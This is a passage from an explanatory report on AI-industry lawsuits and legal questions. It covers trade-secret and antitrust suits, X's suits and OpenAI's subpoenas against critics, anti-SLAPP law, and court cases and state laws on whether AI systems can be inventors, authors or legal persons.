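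Sutskever's deposition supplied many details about November 2023, when the board fired Altman and reinstated him within days. He had written the independent directors a 52-page memo accusing Altman of a pattern of lying. He also testified that after the firing the board discussed a merger with Anthropic. At the trial, former directors Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley described the decision to fire Altman, and Brockman disclosed that his stake was worth about $30 billion.

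Researchers, journalists and regulators could not have compelled most of this evidence. Each side's lawyers chose the documents that helped their case, and emails between quarreling founders are a poor guide to how a company works today. But witnesses testified under oath and faced hostile questions, which makes the record more useful than the companies' own accounts. A suit brought partly for competitive reasons can therefore benefit the public.

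### xAI's trade-secret case

Trade-secret suits can put direct pressure on hiring. California does not enforce most agreements that stop employees from joining a competitor, but an AI company there can sue over trade secrets that departing engineers take with them.

In August 2025 xAI sued a former engineer, Xuechen Li, alleging that he had admitted taking secrets about its Grok chatbot. A court granted a temporary restraining order after finding that xAI would probably succeed against him, according to the law firm Beck Reed Riden. In September xAI also sued OpenAI. To win under the federal Defend Trade Secrets Act, xAI had to show that OpenAI acquired a trade secret by improper means, or disclosed or used one without consent.

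The complaint focused on two engineers, Li and Jimmy Fraiture. xAI alleged that an OpenAI recruiter sent Li a link to a cloud storage location and that Li copied xAI's source code to his own cloud account the next day. OpenAI replied in its *Motion to Dismiss, or in the Alternative, to Strike* (2025) that the link led to hiring paperwork and that xAI never alleged the code had reached OpenAI. Li had accepted an offer but never worked there. Fraiture did join OpenAI, but by xAI's own account he had deleted the files before he started.

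Judge Rita Lin, who also heard Anthropic's case against the government, dismissed the amended complaint in February 2026. She accepted that both engineers had moved source code to their own devices but saw no sign that OpenAI had told them to. xAI's lawyers said they could not get evidence of such instructions until discovery, according to the Daily Journal. This is a problem for a company whose secrets have been stolen, because the proof may exist only in the competitor's files. But if suspicion were enough to start discovery, any company that lost an engineer could search the new employer's records.

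Lin gave xAI another chance and then dismissed the case for good on June 15. xAI had added an allegation that OpenAI asked a new employee to discuss his earlier work. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Again Defeats X.AI Trade Secrets Suit Over Code, Ex-Staff* (2026) reports Lin's concern that this theory could make employers liable whenever they ask candidates about past jobs. On July 13, xAI filed a notice of appeal and OpenAI requested its legal expenses. The statute lets a judge award fees against a plaintiff that brought its claim in bad faith, an exception to the American rule that each side pays its own legal fees.

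OpenAI says that Musk sued to frighten xAI's employees into staying. The strongest support for this is that the complaint named several people and, according to OpenAI, alleged little more about them than that they had seen confidential information and changed employers. Being named in a federal complaint can worry an engineer who has done nothing wrong. Still, the restraining order indicates that xAI had a real grievance against Li, and its mistake may have been to assume that OpenAI was behind what he did. It is unknown whether the suit kept anyone at xAI. OpenAI avoided having to open its files to a rival's lawyers, which would have been more damaging.

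Had the case continued, xAI would have needed to prove that OpenAI used its secrets. Beck Reed Riden's *The Black Box Problem in AI Trade Secret Litigation* describes this as perhaps the harder problem. A stolen training method leaves no recognizable copy in a finished model, so a plaintiff would have to look for evidence in the competitor's training code, experiment logs and internal messages. These are among the most sensitive records an AI developer has, which makes discovery in these cases more intrusive.

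### Apple and OpenAI accuse each other

Apple sued OpenAI in July 2026 over OpenAI's plans for consumer hardware. It also named two former Apple employees and io Products, a hardware start-up OpenAI had bought. Law360's *Apple Says Even More OpenAI Workers Stole Trade Secrets* reports that a month later Apple said at least 11 more former employees had kept or used its information, and called this "misappropriation at the organizational level." Apple is trying to establish a link between departing employees and their new employer, which xAI could not do.

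In October OpenAI told the court that a former employee had taken confidential files about an unreleased product to Apple, and it asked for time to investigate and possibly bring counterclaims (Law360, *OpenAI Tells Court Ex-Worker Took Confidential Files To Apple*). Employees move in both directions between these companies, so a plaintiff that asks to search a competitor's files can expect the competitor to ask to search its files too.

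### The antitrust case over the iPhone

In August 2025 xAI and X, Musk's social network, sued Apple and OpenAI in federal court in Texas. Apple had built ChatGPT into the iPhone so that its Siri assistant could pass questions to the chatbot. The plaintiffs said the arrangement was exclusive and helped Apple and OpenAI monopolize the markets for smartphones and chatbots. They also accused Apple of favoring ChatGPT in its App Store. Chatbot developers learn from users' questions, and on the plaintiffs' account the deal gave OpenAI a huge supply of these questions while raising its rivals' costs of finding users.

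The plaintiffs rely on a recognized theory, that an agreement shutting competitors out of the main route to customers can violate antitrust law. The judge let the case proceed past the motions to dismiss, but the plaintiffs may have more trouble with the facts. In early 2026 Apple agreed to use Google's Gemini models in a new version of Siri, which is hard to reconcile with an exclusive commitment to OpenAI. DeepSeek, a Chinese competitor, also reached the top of the App Store's free-app chart in January 2025, after the ChatGPT deal began.

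X and xAI, by then called SpaceXAI, dropped their claims against Apple in September 2026 and kept those against OpenAI. The parties did not publish the terms (Constantin, 2026, *xAI dismisses its Apple claims, with no terms disclosed*), so Apple might have paid, promised Grok better treatment or given up nothing.

OpenAI made an emergency request to see the settlement, arguing that its terms might undermine the remaining claims. If Apple had agreed to put Grok on the iPhone, for example, the plaintiffs could hardly keep claiming that OpenAI had shut them out. The judge reviewed the settlement privately, found it irrelevant to the case against OpenAI, and refused the request, according to Law360's *OpenAI Can't See SpaceXAI, Apple Antitrust Settlement Terms*.

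The settlement may put more pressure on OpenAI. Courts triple damages in federal antitrust cases, and each member of a conspiracy can owe the whole amount. In *Texas Industries v. Radcliff Materials* (1981), the Supreme Court held that a defendant who pays cannot make the others contribute. If a jury found $1 billion in damages and Apple had settled for $100 million, OpenAI could owe the remaining $2.9 billion. The last defendant therefore has a strong reason to settle even a claim it would probably defeat.

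Suing a company's partner can also make other partners cautious, but there is no public evidence that Apple treated OpenAI differently because of this case. Relations between Apple and OpenAI had worsened by the time Apple settled, but Apple's own trade-secret suit is a better explanation for that than anything Musk did.

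## Lawsuits and subpoenas against critics

OpenAI used its own lawyers to fight the suits from xAI and Apple, and it raised the possibility of counterclaims against Apple. A researcher or campaign group that criticizes an AI company can seldom do the same. Defending one lawsuit can cost a small nonprofit more than it spends in a year on everything else, and its director loses weeks to legal paperwork. Sources and donors may stay away if they fear a court will expose their names.

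### Being sued and being subpoenaed

A company can sue a critic. If it is already in a lawsuit with someone else, it can instead send the critic a subpoena, a legal demand for documents or testimony. In federal court, a lawyer can sign the subpoena without asking a judge.

| | A lawsuit against the critic | A subpoena in someone else's case |
|---|---|---|
| First deadline | Usually 21 days to respond | Usually 14 days to object in writing |
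| If the critic does nothing | It loses by default | It risks contempt of court |
| What it can cost | Damages, legal fees and staff time | Legal fees and staff time |
| Main defenses | A motion to dismiss or, in many states, an anti-SLAPP motion | A written objection, or a motion to cancel or narrow the demand |

A subpoenaed group can object in writing at little cost, and the company must then ask a judge to enforce the subpoena. The judge has to protect anyone who isn't a party to the lawsuit from significant expense. The group can also invoke the First Amendment. In *NAACP v. Alabama* (1958), the Supreme Court refused to let Alabama obtain the civil rights group's membership lists, because disclosure would make people afraid to join. The Ninth Circuit gave a political campaign's internal messages similar protection in *Perry v. Schwarzenegger* (2010). But a group needs a lawyer to make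 these arguments well, and it must preserve its files in the meantime.

A critic who is sued can raise the same objections during discovery, but has a harder time arguing that the documents are irrelevant, because the case is about the critic's own conduct.

### X's suit against the Center for Countering Digital Hate

The Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a nonprofit with American and British arms, reports on harmful material on social media and urges companies to stop advertising next to it. In February 2023, CCDH reported that Twitter, which Musk had bought the previous October, could earn up to $19 million a year in advertising from ten accounts it had once banned. Musk renamed the company X that July, and it sued CCDH on July 31.

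X sued over how CCDH had obtained its data. CCDH had used a software tool to collect 9,615 public posts from the ten accounts, although X's terms of service prohibit scraping, or automated copying. X also said that CCDH had borrowed a login from the European Climate Foundation, a Dutch nonprofit, to search posts on Brandwatch, a commercial analytics service. X did not claim defamation, which would have required it to show that CCDH's statements were false and, because X is a public figure, that CCDH knew this or recklessly ignored it.

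X brought a claim for breach of contract over the scraping. It brought three more over the borrowed login, one under the federal computer-hacking law and two alleging that CCDH had interfered with X's contract with Brandwatch. X demanded at least tens of millions of dollars for advertising it said it lost after companies read CCDH's work.

Judge Charles Breyer dismissed every claim in *X Corp v. Center for Countering Digital Hate, Inc., et al* (2024) less than eight months after X sued, writing that the case was "about punishing the Defendants for their speech."

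The contract claim failed because a plaintiff can recover only losses that the parties could have foreseen when they made the contract. CCDH accepted the terms in 2019, and Breyer thought it could not have known then that Musk would buy the company and readmit banned users, or that advertisers would leave over a report about it. The First Amendment was a second obstacle, because a company seeking damages for reputational harm from a publication has to meet the requirements of a defamation claim, whatever it calls its suit. X's lawyers conceded at the hearing that they had alleged no loss that would have occurred if CCDH had scraped the posts and then discarded them.

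The hacking claim required at least $5,000 in losses from technological harm, such as corrupted files. CCDH had searched Brandwatch's servers but damaged nothing. The interference claims required that CCDH had caused Brandwatch to break its contract, but Brandwatch had not known about the borrowed login.

X asked to amend its complaint to add the cost of investigating the scraping and strengthening its defenses. Breyer refused because the posts were public, scraping is routine, and he suspected X wanted to make CCDH spend more time and money on the case.

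The ruling for CCDH is narrow. Breyer did not decide whether scraping broke the contract, or whether courts should refuse to enforce such terms against public-interest research, as civil-liberties groups argue in EFF's *Brief of Amici Curiae American Civil Liberties Union* (2024). X has since added a fixed price to its terms, $15,000 per million posts, for anyone who views more than a million in a day, which answers the objection about foreseeable losses. CCDH's 9,615 posts would fall far below that threshold, but a large academic study might not. The contract theory could also be used against people who test chatbots, since they usually need an account and AI companies' terms often restrict automated use.

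X appealed, and the Ninth Circuit heard the case on September 30, 2026. According to Law360's *9th Circ. Judges Doubt X's Claims Against Anti-Hate Group*, one judge questioned the contract damages, and another doubted that the nonprofits could be liable for publishing true information. The Knight Institute's *X Corp. v. Center for Countering Digital Hate* shows that the court had not ruled by early December. CCDH won quickly, but more than three years after X sued, it still doesn't know whether it will have to defend the case again.

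Other researchers may have taken the suit as a warning. Breyer cites a survey of 167 academics and researchers that found more than 100 studies of X had been diverted, stalled or canceled. Over half of those interviewed mentioned fear of a lawsuit. X had also ended free access to its data in 2023, which could stall a study by itself, so the survey does not show how many studies the suit stopped.

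### X's suits against Media Matters

In November 2023 Media Matters, a left-leaning media watchdog, published images of major companies' advertisements beside pro-Nazi posts on X. Musk promised "a thermonuclear lawsuit," and within days X sued in the Northern District of Texas, where neither side was based, according to Michigan Public (2025). X disputes the truth of the reporting, accusing Media Matters of manipulating its feed to manufacture the pairings. It claims business disparagement, which covers false statements that damage a company's trade. Media Matters can reply that the advertisements really appeared where it said, so much depends on whether its report misled readers about how often this happened.

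In August 2024, Judge Reed O'Connor, who owned Tesla stock, refused to dismiss X's suit against its critics. Robertson questioned O'Connor's interest in the success of Musk, who runs Tesla, in *Judge who owns Tesla stock greenlights X lawsuit against critics*. Tesla is not a party to the case, and owning its shares does not automatically disqualify a judge.

During discovery, X sought the names of Media Matters' donors. O'Connor ordered the group to provide them, but the Fifth Circuit suspended the order in October 2024 because the demand was too broad. That month, Media Matters accused X of "jamming the wheels of discovery" by withholding material on Musk's role in content moderation, according to Law360's case page, *X Corp. v Media Matters for America et al*. In April 2026, 29 months into the case, O'Connor ordered Media Matters to give X lists of its employees and information about its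 editorial process (Brewer, 2026, *Judge Orders Media Matters To Give X Its Employee Lists*).

X's affiliates also sued Media Matters in Ireland and Singapore. In March 2025 Media Matters sued X in San Francisco, arguing that X's terms of service had required X to bring its claims there. A judge granted a preliminary injunction, and X appealed. The Ninth Circuit's judges were troubled that Media Matters had waited 15 months to invoke the clause, according to Bloomberg Law's *Media Matters’ Delay in Suing X Troubles Ninth Circuit Judges* (2025).

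Media Matters laid off staff in May 2024. Katherine Abughazaleh, who was among them, said "a dozen colleagues" had also lost their jobs and blamed billionaires with "armies of lawyers," according to *Media Matters hit by layoffs after legal battles with Elon Musk*. The New York Times reported in July 2025 that the group had incurred about $15 million in legal fees and had considered closing.

Some of these costs came from government investigations rather than from X. The attorneys general of Texas and Missouri demanded documents from Media Matters, and the FTC did the same in May 2025. Judges blocked the demands as probable retaliation for protected speech. The FTC's case ended in a settlement on May 4, 2026, in which each side paid its own costs, according to Mondaq's *FTC settles with watchdog journalism non profit Media Matters for America*. Media Matters therefore had to pay its lawyers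 even though it had persuaded a judge to block the FTC's demand.

### OpenAI's subpoenas to nonprofits

OpenAI used its case against Musk to seek documents from groups that had criticized its restructuring. On August 19, 2025, a man came with legal papers to the home of Tyler Johnston, the founder and only employee of the Midas Project, which had published a 50-page report on OpenAI's history (Field, 2025, *These nonprofits lobbied to regulate OpenAI — then the subpoenas came*). A sheriff's deputy served Nathan Calvin, the general counsel of Encode, at home.

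OpenAI subpoenaed at least seven nonprofits, according to Particle News' *OpenAI's subpoenas draw backlash from nonprofits in Musk lawsuit*, which summarizes other outlets' reporting. The company sought donor information and every communication that mentioned Musk, Meta or Mark Zuckerberg. Johnston said OpenAI also wanted his communications with journalists and lawmakers. Calvin said it asked for private messages about SB 53, a California safety bill sponsored by Encode that the legislature was then considering. Both saw the demands as intimidation.

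According to The Decoder's *OpenAI accused of pressuring AI regulation advocates with subpoenas*, Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, replied that Encode had sided with Musk early and that OpenAI wanted to know about conflicts of interest and ties to competitors. He said that having a sheriff serve subpoenas is standard. He also said that OpenAI had not opposed SB 53 and had only submitted comments on harmonizing it with other standards.

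OpenAI's counterclaims accused Musk of running a harassment campaign, so secret payments from him to its critics would have been relevant evidence. Musk had also asked Zuckerberg to help finance his bid for OpenAI, which explains OpenAI's questions about Meta. But six of the seven groups had no part in the lawsuit, and the seventh had only filed a supporting brief. OpenAI could have found out whether Musk funded them by requesting records of any money from him. Messages to legislators about a safety bill have much less to do with whether Musk harassed OpenAI.

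Encode objected in writing, said that Musk did not fund it and handed over nothing. According to Calvin, OpenAI did not pursue the matter, so no court ruled on whether the demand was proper. Objecting worked, but making a broad demand cost OpenAI very little. Some groups reported that insurers had refused to cover them and that legal work had slowed them down. A small publisher may depend on insurance to pay for its defense if it is sued, so a refusal can make it more cautious about what it publishes long after the subpoena lapses.

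### How an anti-SLAPP motion works

A strategic lawsuit against public participation, or SLAPP, burdens someone for speaking on a public matter. More than 35 states have laws against such suits, and California's is among the strongest.

In a California state court, the defendant normally has 60 days after receiving the complaint to file a special motion to strike. Filing it pauses discovery, though the judge can allow specific requests for good cause. The defendant must first show that the claim arises from speech or petitioning on a public issue. Breyer held that gathering data for a report counts, even if done improperly, because the court considers impropriety at the next step.

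The burden then shifts to the plaintiff to show a probability of winning. Allegations alone can defeat an ordinary motion to dismiss, but here the plaintiff needs evidence that would support a verdict if a jury believed it, usually before seeing any of the defendant's files. If the plaintiff fails, the judge strikes the claim and the plaintiff pays the defendant's legal fees for the motion. The defendant pays the plaintiff's fees only if the motion was frivolous or meant solely to cause delay.

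Suppose a motion costs a nonprofit $80,000 and has an 80 percent chance of success, while defending the rest of the case would cost $1 million. If the plaintiff must reimburse the $80,000 when the motion succeeds, the nonprofit spends money only when it fails, and then it spends $1.08 million. Its average cost is $216,000, so it has far less reason to settle than if it faced the full bill. Without the fee award, the average would rise only to $280,000, because most of the saving comes from ending the case early. The fee award still matters a lot to a group that has trouble finding $80,000, because a lawyer who expects the plaintiff to pay may take the case without charging the client.

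An anti-SLAPP motion would not have helped the Midas Project, because it strikes legal claims, and a subpoena to an outsider makes none.

### Why the protection is weaker in federal court

Federal judges who hear claims under state law apply the state's substantive rules but their own procedure. Anti-SLAPP laws have elements of both, because they protect speech through a motion and a pause in discovery, and federal courts have their own rules on these. The federal appeals courts that cover New York, Texas, Florida and Washington, D.C., have refused to apply such laws. In X's two cases, CCDH could use California's statute, while Media Matters, in a federal court in Texas, had only an ordinary motion to dismiss. The claims also differed, so the choice of court may not explain the results by itself.

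The Ninth Circuit applies California's law in a reduced form. If the defendant argues that the complaint is legally inadequate, the judge uses the ordinary test for a motion to dismiss, as Breyer did. If the defendant argues that the plaintiff lacks evidence, the plaintiff usually gets discovery first. The statute also does not cover federal claims, so Breyer had to dismiss the hacking claim separately. The main advantage left to a defendant in federal court is the fee award.

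In *Gopher Media v. Melone* (2025), the Ninth Circuit ended defendants' right to appeal immediately when a federal court denies an anti-SLAPP motion. They must now normally wait until the case ends. The decision left the anti-SLAPP statute in place, although some of the judges would have stopped applying it in federal court. Their view gained support in January 2026, when the Supreme Court held in *Berk v. Choy* that a Delaware rule requiring an expert's affidavit in malpractice suits does not apply in federal court, because the federal rules already govern what a plaintiff must provide at the start. Opponents of anti-SLAPP motions can make much the same argument.

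### The EU directive

The European Union adopted an anti-SLAPP directive in 2024 and gave member states until May 7, 2026, to write it into national law. The directive lets courts dismiss manifestly unfounded claims early, and the plaintiff must substantiate its claim once the defendant applies for dismissal. Courts can also require the plaintiff to provide security for costs, order it to pay the defendant's legal expenses and penalize it if the suit was abusive.

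The directive covers only civil cases with a cross-border element. It excludes disputes in which both parties and all the relevant facts are in one country, although national legislators can extend protection to them. If a company based outside the EU brings an abusive suit in a foreign court against someone in the EU, the defendant can seek compensation at home. A body such as the European Climate Foundation, which X also sued in California, could in principle use that rule in a future case.

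### When the company has a real complaint

Critics can break contracts and publish falsehoods, and a small budget does not excuse either. CCDH argued that a rich opponent could crush it with legal costs. Breyer acknowledged the imbalance but replied that the law does not bar a big company with a sound claim from suing a small nonprofit.

X says its case against CCDH is about the security of its data, according to MediaPost's *Musk Battles Hate Speech Researchers*. It calls its claims "vanilla breach of contract" in a filing quoted in MLex's *X Corp. moves to revive data-scraping case* (2024). The security argument is stronger for the Brandwatch login than for the scraped posts, which anyone could read. A company that licenses data to paying customers has a legitimate interest in keeping other people out. X also argues that CCDH was engaged in activism, not newsgathering, according to MediaPost's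 *X Petitions To Revive Claims Against Hate Speech Researchers*. This argument is less persuasive because the First Amendment protects activists as well as reporters.

Courts hold publishers and activists to ordinary law. In *Cohen v. Cowles Media* (1991), the Supreme Court let a source sue newspapers that printed his name after promising him confidentiality. He lost his job as a result. More recently, the Ninth Circuit upheld damages against anti-abortion activists who infiltrated Planned Parenthood's conferences and secretly recorded its staff. Planned Parenthood could recover what it spent on security because it would have needed the protection even if the activists had never released a video, whereas X could not identify a comparable loss.

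Anti-SLAPP laws can also obstruct people with good claims. A person defamed by a newspaper may need its internal emails to prove that it knew the story was false, but the pause on discovery prevents access to them. Companies also use anti-SLAPP motions. In 2003, California's legislature found that defendants were abusing the state's law and excluded many advertising disputes from it. In California's state courts, a defendant who loses the motion can appeal immediately, which generally halts the case and may delay a valid suit by a year or more. *Gopher Media* ended these immediate appeals in the Ninth Circuit's federal courts.

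### Counting SLAPPs

The Coalition Against SLAPPs in Europe, an alliance of advocacy groups, counted 1,049 SLAPPs in Europe between 2010 and 2023. The Business & Human Rights Resource Centre, which tracks corporate conduct, found 355 cases worldwide with the hallmarks of a SLAPP between 2015 and 2021. The worldwide figure is lower partly because it covers fewer years and only suits connected to business. Both organizations campaign against SLAPPs and decide for themselves which cases qualify.

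Whether a suit counts as a SLAPP can depend on the definition. George Pring and Penelope Canan, the University of Denver professors who coined the term in the 1980s, counted only suits against people who had tried to influence the government, and their early research covered 228 of them. Neither of X's suits would fit that definition, because CCDH and Media Matters were addressing the public and advertisers. EFF considers the CCDH suit a defamation claim in disguise and would presumably count it, while X would not.

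Court rulings are a more neutral guide, but they don't necessarily show that a plaintiff misused the courts. Goldman's *Court Says Twitter Misused Litigation to Punish Defendants for Their Speech* treats Breyer's decision as a finding that X did. Breyer did say that X meant to punish CCDH, but California's test does not require a bad motive. A judge strikes a claim if it arises from protected speech and will probably fail, so a plaintiff who sincerely believes in a weak case can also lose. A count of successful motions to strike would include some suits brought in good faith. It would miss suits that settle early, along with subpoenas and threatening letters, and nobody has a reliable count of the reports that researchers decided not to publish.

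## Asking courts to treat an AI system as a person

X, OpenAI and the nonprofits they pursued can all appear in court because each has legal personhood, the capacity to hold legal rights or duties and to sue or be sued in its own name. A legal person need not be human, and corporations and cities have long had this status. AI systems do not have it, and no American court has recognized one as a legal person. No suit in an AI system's name has progressed far.

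People who discuss AI personhood often conflate three claims: that an AI can be the author of a picture or the inventor of a device, that it can be a party to a lawsuit, and that it has rights, such as a right not to be deleted. A court could accept one and reject the others. For example, a baby has rights but needs an adult to sue for it, and maritime law lets a creditor sue a ship, though nobody thinks ships have rights. The best-known AI cases concern only authorship and invention.

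### Stephen Thaler's cases

Thaler, an American computer scientist, says that DABUS, an AI system he built, devised a food container and an emergency light without human help. He applied for patents in several countries, naming DABUS as the inventor and claiming the patents for himself as its owner.

In *Thaler v. Vidal* (2022), the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Federal Circuit set aside the question of "the rights, if any, of AI systems" and looked to the Patent Act, which defines an inventor as an "individual." According to Alston & Bird's *Patent Case Summaries* (2022), the judges relied on a Supreme Court statement that this word ordinarily means a human being and found no sign that Congress meant anything else. The Supreme Court declined to hear the case in 2023.

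The UK Supreme Court unanimously ruled against Thaler in *Thaler v Comptroller-General of Patents, Designs and Trade Marks* (2023). British law defines the inventor as the "actual deviser" of an invention, and IPwars' *UKSC rejects Thaler and DABUS* (2023) quotes the court's conclusion that only a natural person qualifies. Thaler also argued that he owned the inventions of his AI system, DABUS, because he owned DABUS, much as a farmer owns his cows' calves. The judges answered that this rule covers physical things and gives nobody a right to patent a machine's ideas. They did not decide whether the law should protect inventions made by machines, and suggested that Thaler might have done better if he had named himself as the inventor and described DABUS as his tool.

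An Australian judge accepted the AI system DABUS as an inventor in 2021, but an appeals court reversed him the next year. South Africa granted a patent naming DABUS as the inventor, though its patent office does not check whether an invention is new.

Thaler's copyright case concerned a picture made by another of his systems, the Creativity Machine. Sterne Kessler recounts that Thaler listed the machine as the sole author and himself as just the owner. In *Thaler v. Perlmutter* (2025), the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., upheld the Copyright Office's refusal to register the picture. The Copyright Act does not define "author," so the judges looked at its provisions on authors, which make little sense for a machine. The copyright belongs at first to the author, who must therefore be able to own property. It usually lasts for the author's life plus 70 years, and a surviving spouse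 or children can inherit some of the author's rights.

Thaler replied that an employer counts as the author of an employee's work, but the court held that a human must still have created the work. It refused to consider his later argument that he was the author, because he had told the Copyright Office otherwise. The court denied a rehearing, and the Supreme Court declined to hear the case on March 2, 2026. Morgan Lewis' *US Supreme Court Declines to Consider Whether AI Alone Can Create Copyrighted* (2026) notes that the justices could still take up the question in another case.

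A win in any of these cases would have given property to Thaler, not his machines. He might have obtained patents by naming himself as the inventor, but he gave up that chance in order to get a ruling on AI. The decisions barely address AI rights. If a legislature let machines own property, one of the court's reasons in the copyright case would no longer apply, but the provisions on lifespan and heirs would remain.

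### How someone would sue on an AI's behalf

A chatbot can draft a complaint, but a person with legal capacity has to file it. Courts let a "next friend" sue for someone who cannot, usually a child or an adult unable to manage a lawsuit. Under *Whitmore v. Arkansas* (1990), a next friend must explain why the real party cannot appear and must be truly dedicated to that party's interests. Courts also usually require the next friend to have a significant relationship with that party.

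An AI system's developer has the closest relationship to it, but would normally be the defendant. A daily chatbot user has much the same relationship to the chatbot as millions of other users. The user's account of what the chatbot wants would also be weak evidence, since a different prompt might produce the opposite answer.

The next friend must then find a law that allows the AI to sue. In *Cetacean Community v. Bush* (2004), a lawyer sued over Navy sonar in the name of the world's whales, dolphins and porpoises. The Ninth Circuit held that the Constitution does not prevent Congress from authorizing suits in an animal's name, since Congress can do so for corporations. But the animals also needed statutory standing, or permission to sue under the statute they relied on. The court found that Congress would have said so plainly if it had meant to let animals sue under the environmental laws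 at issue, and it dismissed the case.

*Naruto v. Slater* (2018) applied this rule to copyright. A macaque in Indonesia had taken pictures of itself with the photographer David Slater's camera. People for the Ethical Treatment of Animals (PETA) sued Slater as the monkey's next friend. The Ninth Circuit held that PETA had no significant relationship with the monkey, and that only Congress could allow next friends for animals anyway. It reluctantly followed *Cetacean* in accepting that the monkey had alleged an injury, but found nothing in the Copyright Act that lets animals sue.

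Congress has not authorized AI systems to sue either, so their suits would fail for the same reason. They might fail even earlier, because experts disagree about whether anything can hurt an AI, whereas whales can show that sonar hurts them.

A person can assert her own rights instead of asking a court to recognize an AI system's. PETA tried this with laboratory monkeys, claiming a First Amendment right to hear from them. In 2026 a federal court held that PETA lacked standing, according to Duane Morris' *PETA's Monkey Speech Claim Fails*. A user who wanted to stop a company from retiring a chatbot would have an even harder case, because the First Amendment does not bind private companies.

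### Habeas corpus for elephants

Habeas corpus is a procedure in which a judge makes a jailer justify holding a prisoner. Judges developed much of it, so a court might extend it without new legislation. The Nonhuman Rights Project, an American advocacy group, has filed habeas petitions on behalf of chimpanzees and elephants.

In 2022 the Nonhuman Rights Project asked New York's highest court to move Happy, an elephant at the Bronx Zoo, to a sanctuary. The court refused by five votes to two. The majority accepted that elephants are intelligent and deserve compassion, but held that habeas corpus protects the liberty of human beings. It reasoned that animals cannot take on legal duties, and it feared that a ruling for Happy would unsettle farming, medical research and pet ownership. It left any change in the law to the legislature.

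Judge Rowan Wilson replied in dissent that courts had used habeas corpus for enslaved people, wives and children when the law gave them few rights. In his view, the court could therefore ask whether Happy's confinement was unjust without first deciding that she was a person. Judge Jenny Rivera, also dissenting, argued that captivity kept Happy from living as an elephant and that the court had the power to free her.

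The Colorado Supreme Court ruled against five zoo elephants in January 2025 without dissent. Justice Maria Berkenkotter wrote that the legal question "boils down to whether an elephant is a person," according to the ABA Journal. The court held that an elephant is not a person and so has no standing to seek habeas corpus under Colorado law, however highly people regard it.

The objection about legal duties would be weaker against an AI system than against an elephant, because an AI system can follow rules and make payments. But Happy's lawyers could draw on decades of research into how elephants think and suffer, and there is much less evidence about AI. A habeas petition would also have to specify who is confined, which is hard when a company can run thousands of copies of one model at once. Even if a judge wanted to release them, there is no equivalent of an elephant sanctuary to send them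 to.

### What the losing suits gained

The Colorado court observed that judges had denied all of the group's habeas petitions, in a passage quoted in Duane Morris' *Colorado Supreme Court Concludes (Unsurprisingly) That Elephants Aren't Persons*. The group has still persuaded some individual judges. In 2018 a New York judge, Eugene Fahey, voted against hearing a chimpanzee case but wrote that he doubted an earlier refusal. Four years later the same court heard Happy's case, and in 2023 Wilson became its chief judge. Michigan's Supreme Court turned down a chimpanzee case in 2026, but Justice Elizabeth Welch would have heard it (Coleman, 2026, *Animal Rights Group Loses Michigan Supreme Court Bid to Free Chimpanzees*). In October 2026, Hawaii's Supreme Court was considering the case of two Honolulu elephants (Charles, 2026, *Animal Rights Activists Ask Court to Treat Elephants Like Humans*).

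The publicity also helped outside court. In 2023 the city of Ojai, California, passed an ordinance recognizing elephants' right to bodily liberty. PETA got a settlement in a case it was losing. While its appeal was pending, Slater, who said the litigation had left him short of money, agreed to give a quarter of his future income from the photos to charities that protect macaques. The Ninth Circuit decided the appeal anyway, setting a precedent unfavorable to PETA and ordering it to pay Slater's legal fees for the appeal.

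These suits also helped prompt legislation against the plaintiffs' cause. According to Davis in *NhRP argues Utah court must allow H.B. 249 lawsuit to proceed*, the lawmaker who wrote Utah's 2024 ban on nonhuman personhood cited the case of Happy, an elephant, as one reason for it. The ban covers AI as well as animals, so it also applies to anyone who sues on behalf of an AI in Utah.

### A company with no human members

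Shawn Bayern, a law professor at Florida State University, proposed another route in papers published in 2014 and 2015. A person would found a limited liability company (LLC) as its only member, or owner, and sign an operating agreement requiring the company to do whatever a certain program decides. She would transfer the program and some money to the company, then resign as a member. The program would still not be a legal person, but it would control a company that is one, and that company could own property, make contracts and sue.

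Several objections concern the LLC's lack of members. Many states dissolve an LLC that has had no members for a set period, often 90 days. Bayern answered that some states let the operating agreement override that rule, and that two such companies could own each other. His argument looks weaker in Delaware, whose code defines an LLC as having one or more members. A judge could also decide that legislators never meant to permit ownerless companies, even if a literal reading of the statute allows them.

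Others think the plan could work and would be dangerous. In *Algorithmic Entities* (2018), the law professor Lynn LoPucki warned that criminals could use such companies, which would have no owner for the police to arrest or the victims to sue.

Delaware officials want to test a version of AI legal personhood that still includes an owner. In *Delaware proposes testing the AIC, a new legal entity for agents*, Nay and Patibanda-Sanchez (2026) argue that AI agents will do business with or without a legal form, and that having one gives their victims an entity to sue. Nay runs an AI company that is developing the program with the state, and Patibanda-Sanchez is Delaware's secretary of state.

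The Delaware General Assembly's *An Act to Amend Title 6 of the Delaware Code* (2026), a draft bill, describes an "artificial intelligence company" run by an AI agent. The company must have exactly one member, either a human being or a conventional Delaware business, so AI-run companies cannot own one another. It dissolves if it has no member. Spotlight Delaware (2026) reports that legislators are likely to introduce the bill in 2027.

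The draft would help victims by having courts presume that the AI agent intended the foreseeable consequences of its acts. Many legal claims require intent or knowledge, which is hard to prove when a machine acts on its own. In exchange, the draft shields the member from liability as long as the company holds a minimum amount of capital set by the state, with exceptions for fraud, willful violations of law and business outside the company's stated purpose. If the minimum were $1 million and a company holding only that much caused $10 million in harm, its assets would cover a tenth of the loss. The victims could collect the rest from the member only by showing that an exception applied.

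Nay and Patibanda-Sanchez, who support the bill, write that the company could sue at the AI agent's direction, but the June draft allows only the member to sue in the company's name. Under that rule, an AI agent could run the business but could not decide to sue a rival or a regulator.

### State laws that bar AI personhood

Four states had banned AI personhood by September 2026, and legislators in twelve states had introduced bills to ban it since 2022, according to AI Frontiers' *It's Too Early to Ban AI Personhood* (2026).

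| State | Measure | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Idaho | 2022 law covering AI, animals, inanimate objects and the environment | In force |
| North Dakota | 2023 law | In force |
| Utah | HB 249, a 2024 law covering AI and ten other categories | In force; court challenge pending in June 2026 |
| Tennessee | SB 837, passed in April 2026 | Enacted |
| Ohio | HB 469 | In a House committee as of June 2026 |
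| Oklahoma | HB 3546 | Passed the House 94 to 2 in March 2026; not enacted by September |

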